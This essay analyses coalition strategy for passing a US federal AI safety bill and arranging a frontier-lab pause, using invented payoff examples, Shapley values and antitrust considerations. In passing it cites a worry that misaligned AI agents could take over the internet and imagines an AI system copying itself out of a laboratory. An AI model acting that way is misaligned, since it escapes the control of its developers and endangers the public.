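In June, Obernolte needed a Democrat to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Starting in January, Trahan will need at least four Republican senators and the president's signature. She can pass the bill in the House without Obernolte, its other author, so his value to her depends on whether he can influence people outside the House.

He has some advantages there. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes a legislator who has stayed close to Trump's wing of the party and whom Trump has endorsed several times. He also has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. A Republican senator who distrusts safety groups might believe him when he says a duty is workable.

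His influence appears limited, however. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that neither he nor Trahan holds a leadership post on the committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, and Bullock saw no sign that either party's leaders backed them. Although his party controlled the House, none of the bills from his package had reached the floor by mid-September.

Dropping Obernolte lets Trahan get much more of what she wants into the bill, which is worthwhile if the bill's chance of becoming law doesn't fall too far. In the invented example, the safety group values the floor at 6 and the narrower July preemption at 3, so it should prefer the floor unless Obernolte's support would at least double the bill's chance. Trahan should therefore go ahead without him if he would raise it from 10% to only 15%, but keep him and accept the July clause if he would raise it to 30% because the president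 trusts him.

Her allies would not all agree with her. The child-safety group and the union score the two versions equally, so they should want whichever is more likely to pass, which might be Obernolte's. The state legislators lose under his version and gain under hers. On these scores, if Trahan went back to the July bill, the child-safety group and the union would have no reason to fight it as they fought the June draft, but the state legislators still would have one.

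The House could pass the floor in January, and she could decide later whether to offer Republican senators preemption. The risk is that once the floor has passed one chamber, partners will treat it as theirs and see any retreat from it as a betrayal.

The 98 Republicans who signed the state legislators' letter might reach some of the same senators as Obernolte, and they would not ask for a ceiling. So far, they have only asked Congress to leave state law alone. Some of them may also not want federal safety duties, so Trahan would have to find out which ones before counting on them as a substitute for Obernolte.

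If four Republican senators still insist on a uniform rule, she could combine the July bill's narrow preemption with the June draft's three-year limit. Safety groups would lose less than under either earlier version, since states could write stricter laws again after three years. State legislators would still lose power for those three years, and she would be asking them to accept that just when she needed their help with their own states' senators.

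## When another partner is worth its price

Comparing Trahan's chances with and without Obernolte leaves out what would happen if the bill failed. An advocate who expects another good opportunity next year can turn away partners whom a more pessimistic colleague would accept.

### Counting what follows failure

Let p be the chance that a bill passes, v its value if it passes, and f the value of whatever follows if it fails. The advocate can expect pv + (1 − p)f on average, and a partner is worth adding if it raises that total.

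In an invented example, a bill has a 40% chance of passing without partners and is worth 100 if it passes. A first partner raises the chance to 60%, but its demands cut the bill's value to 80. A second raises the chance to 63% and cuts the value to 70.

| Partners | Chance of passing | Value if passed | Total if f is 30 | Total if f is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100 | 58 | 70 |
| The first | 60% | 80 | 60 | 68 |
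| Both | 63% | 70 | 55.2 | 62.6 |

If f is 30, the advocate should recruit the first partner and stop there. If f is 50, the advocate does best alone.

The first partner turns a defeat into a victory 20% of the time, and the advocate then gets 80 instead of f. But in the 40% of cases where the bill would have passed anyway, the advocate gets 80 instead of 100, an average loss of 8 across all cases. The first partner is therefore worth adding only if f is below 40. With f at 30, the average gain is 0.2 × 50, or 10, but with f at 50 it is only 6. The second partner raises the chance of passage by just three percentage points, and its concessions reduce the advocate's payoff by 6 on average, so it would be worth adding only if failure were a disaster, with f below −130.

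Small errors in the estimates can change the answer. With f at 30, the first partner is worth adding only if it raises the bill's chance of passing to at least 56%. If the advocate expects 60% and the true figure is 55%, adding the partner does slight harm.

### Beliefs about the next chance

Suppose that failure leads to one more attempt at the original bill, which is worth 100 if it passes and nothing if it doesn't. Then f is the percentage chance that the next attempt succeeds. Two advocates who agree on this bill's chances, its value and each partner's demands could still disagree about adding the first partner, and more argument about the partner won't settle it, because one gives the next attempt a 30% chance and the other gives it 50%.

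The dispute over the June draft of the federal AI bill was partly of this kind, because the groups that refused it expected a better offer later. The election then gave them some reason for confidence. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democratic victories and public concern have made a safety law more likely.

Delay can also make a law less valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. If waiting reduces a law's value by 40%, a 50% chance of passing it next time is worth 30 instead of 50, and the first partner is again worth adding.

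Defeated policies sometimes return. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises an economist's study of more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or failed in US referendums since 1900. After 100 years, just under 40% of the policies that failed were in place, compared with just under 80% of those that passed. So f is usually well above zero. But some of the failed policies took decades to pass, which may be too long to wait for a law on AI. The study also found that policies that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form.

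A partner can also lower f. When Wiener wrote his next bill after SB 1047, he didn't restore what he had conceded. If concessions to the first partner carry over in the same way, failing after making them is worth less than failing without them. In the example, the advocate should refuse the partner if the concessions reduce f from 30 to below 25.

Advocates can sometimes raise f themselves. *The Death of Common Law* (Entrikin, 2019) describes how business interests blocked a California privacy bill, AB 375, in 2017. Soon afterwards, campaigners filed a privacy initiative for the November 2018 ballot, so another failure in the legislature would have left the decision to voters. In June 2018 legislators passed a new version of AB 375 with no votes against it, and the campaigners withdrew the initiative. The initiative also made failure in the legislature worse for the companies, because they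 could expect a law passed by voters to be harder to amend than one written by legislators.

### A law that may not last

The calculation so far treats a law as permanent once it passes. Suppose instead that a law has an 80% chance of surviving, and that repeal leaves the advocate with f, the same as failure. With f at 50, standing alone is worth 66 and adding the first partner is worth 64.4. If the partner also raises the law's chance of surviving to 95%, adding it is worth 67.1. The partner is worth adding whenever it raises that chance above about 89%.

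Whether partners make laws more durable is uncertain. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend laws written by diverse coalitions than by strong, unified ones. They counted a coalition as diverse mainly when different parties controlled the branches of government or the House and Senate were far apart. Any federal AI law passed in 2027 will come from a divided government, so it may be less stable than its margin suggests. But their count included amendments that strengthened a law, which an advocate would welcome, as well as those that weakened it.

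The choice of partner may matter more than the number of partners. The legal scholars Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can entrench a policy by designing it to strengthen their allies. The FRONTIER Act might do this by creating work for licensed auditors, who would then have a reason to oppose repeal. But the referendum study found no sign that policies build their own support over time, and attributed their survival mostly to people losing interest in the subject. Policies likely to attract more attention after the vote were less likely to last. AI is likely to attract that kind of attention, and Colorado's AI Act didn't survive long enough to take effect.

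### Getting the same partner for less

For an advocate who puts f at 50, adding the first partner would be worthwhile if gaining its support lowered the bill's value by 10 points instead of 20. Adding it would then be worth 74, compared with 70 for acting alone.

A coalition can win a partner with fewer concessions by asking it to support a single clause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed his own principles for AI legislation and also backed three bills to tighten export controls on advanced chips and related technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lawmakers were negotiating to add the three bills to the annual defence bill, and the sponsors gained the support of a leading AI company without having to satisfy it on the rest of that bill. But such a partner has little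 reason to object if leaders keep its clause and drop everything else.

A sponsor can win a partner's support with a concession outside the bill, without changing its text. In March 2010, President Obama needed the votes of Bart Stupak and other House Democrats who opposed abortion to pass the Affordable Care Act. The House couldn't amend the Senate's text without sending it back to the Senate, where Democrats no longer had 60 votes. Obama instead promised an executive order restating the limits on federal money for abortion, and the bill passed by 219 votes to 212. An executive order is worth less to the partner than a change to the bill, because a later president can revoke it.

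Partners who can't agree on one bill may be able to support different ones. In 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. By mid-September the proposal had gone into the defence bill, according to an unnamed source in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Banks and Schiff didn't have to resolve the quarrel over state laws that held up the larger bills. OpenAI supported both the Obernolte-Trahan framework and the Senate talks, and its policy chief explained, "Whatever we can get through." But separate bills compete for floor time, and a clause that is unpopular by itself may need to be part of a package to pass.

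How much a partner can demand also depends on when the sponsor asks. A partner who joins after the outcome is settled can't demand much, and the last 48 senators who voted to remove the moratorium got nothing for it. But a late recruit whose vote decides the outcome can demand a great deal, as Blackburn did from Senator Cruz. Recruiting early gives a sponsor time to look elsewhere, but it also lets the partner shape an unfinished text. Trahan joined Obernolte before the June draft came out and became its co-author, while a group of House Democrats who weren't among its authors rejected it the day it came out. It makes sense to approach people early if meeting their objections would mean rewriting the bill, and later if they would support it as it stands.

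### A pause without a vote

Some agreements that advocates want don't depend on a vote at all. *Memos for Minimal Coalitions*, a short online proposal, considers who would have to agree to pause the deployment of new AI models for six months. It gives two examples of a minimal coalition, in which the pause fails if any one member refuses:

- The US president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party
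- The chief executives of all the laboratories within six months of the frontier

The proposal is to list everyone who appears in such coalitions and write a memo on each. Each memo would cover what the person has said about AI risk, their incentives, whom they trust, and what evidence, such as an AI system trying to copy itself out of a laboratory, might change their mind. If a company discovered something alarming, its leaders could then consult the memo on how to persuade, for example, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

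The proposal suggests ranking people by Shapley value to decide whose memo to write first. Let V(S) be the expected value of the best plan available if the people in group S are on the advocate's side. A person's Shapley value is how much they add to V when they join, averaged over every order of joining. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over the same orders but measures how often each person is pivotal.

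Suppose there are three laboratory heads. A pause that the two national leaders agree on is worth 100. A pause that only the three heads agree on is worth 60, because nobody can enforce it. If all five agree, the best plan is still worth 100.

A head adds 60 when the other two heads have already joined and the two leaders haven't both joined. This happens in 16 of the 120 possible orders, so each head's value is 60 × 16 ÷ 120, or 8. The five values must add up to 100, so the leaders share the remaining 76 and get 38 each.

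This ranking can mislead an advocate who ignores how likely each person is to agree. President Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax" in September, NDTV Profit reports. If he were certain to refuse a pause, the general secretary's agreement would add nothing in this example, and each laboratory head's value would rise from 8 to 20. An advocate should recalculate the values whenever someone's position becomes clear.

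### Why extra signatures can't fill the gap

In a legislature, one member's vote can replace another's because all votes count equally. In a pause among companies, though, only the head of each laboratory can stop its work. If three of the four leading laboratories pause, the fourth can still release its model, even if a fifth company that is far behind also promises to pause.

If all four heads must agree, and each does so independently with probability 0.8, the pause has a 41% chance. Another signature from outside the group doesn't change that, whereas a 22nd promised vote can more than triple the chance of passing a bill that needs 21. If persuasion raises one head's probability to 0.9, the pause's chance rises to 46%. If instead a fifth laboratory catches up and its head also agrees with probability 0.8, the chance falls to 33%.

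The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause training for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. But Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Extra supporters can still help by influencing the people whose agreement is needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group, argues in *The Coalition* that a coalition makes its members more confident of success, and that they may need this confidence before any of them commits resources.

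Katja Grace, on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, asked why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all say AI poses a huge risk, couldn't simply agree to pause and win over the "other necessary people". In September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But slowing down is a smaller commitment than stopping, and in November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

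Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, the task is to bring in the other parties. If not, their agreement won't bring him in, and none of them can pause Anthropic's work in his place.

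### Who has to be on the list

Whether the heads of Chinese laboratories have to agree depends on how far behind their laboratories are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts the gap at six to seven months, just about at the proposal's six-month line. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies didn't learn from American models. If US companies held back new models, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from and might slow down too, so the United States might not need an agreement with China, at least for delaying releases. The estimate is uncertain because it rests partly on guesses about how much the Chinese companies learn this way.

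The second coalition in the proposal may also be incomplete, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can break US antitrust law. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a safety test, the other developers also pause related work. Felstead points out that the features that make such a pause effective, including firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

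AI companies now face that risk. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission had already said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit claiming that the four companies had unlawfully coordinated a slowdown. Even if the claim fails, company lawyers have a reason to advise against a formal pact. The companies may therefore need the government's agreement as well as one another's.

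Changing a plan can change who has to agree to it. Amodei's September proposal had three steps. Any company could take the first step on its own by admitting outside evaluators. The second required companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support for the legally difficult parts. The third required governments to reach agreements with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

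A law could remove the need for the laboratory heads to agree. Felstead writes that if Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a danger threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The coalition would then need the president and enough legislators to pass the bill, and a sponsor who lost one senator could look for another.
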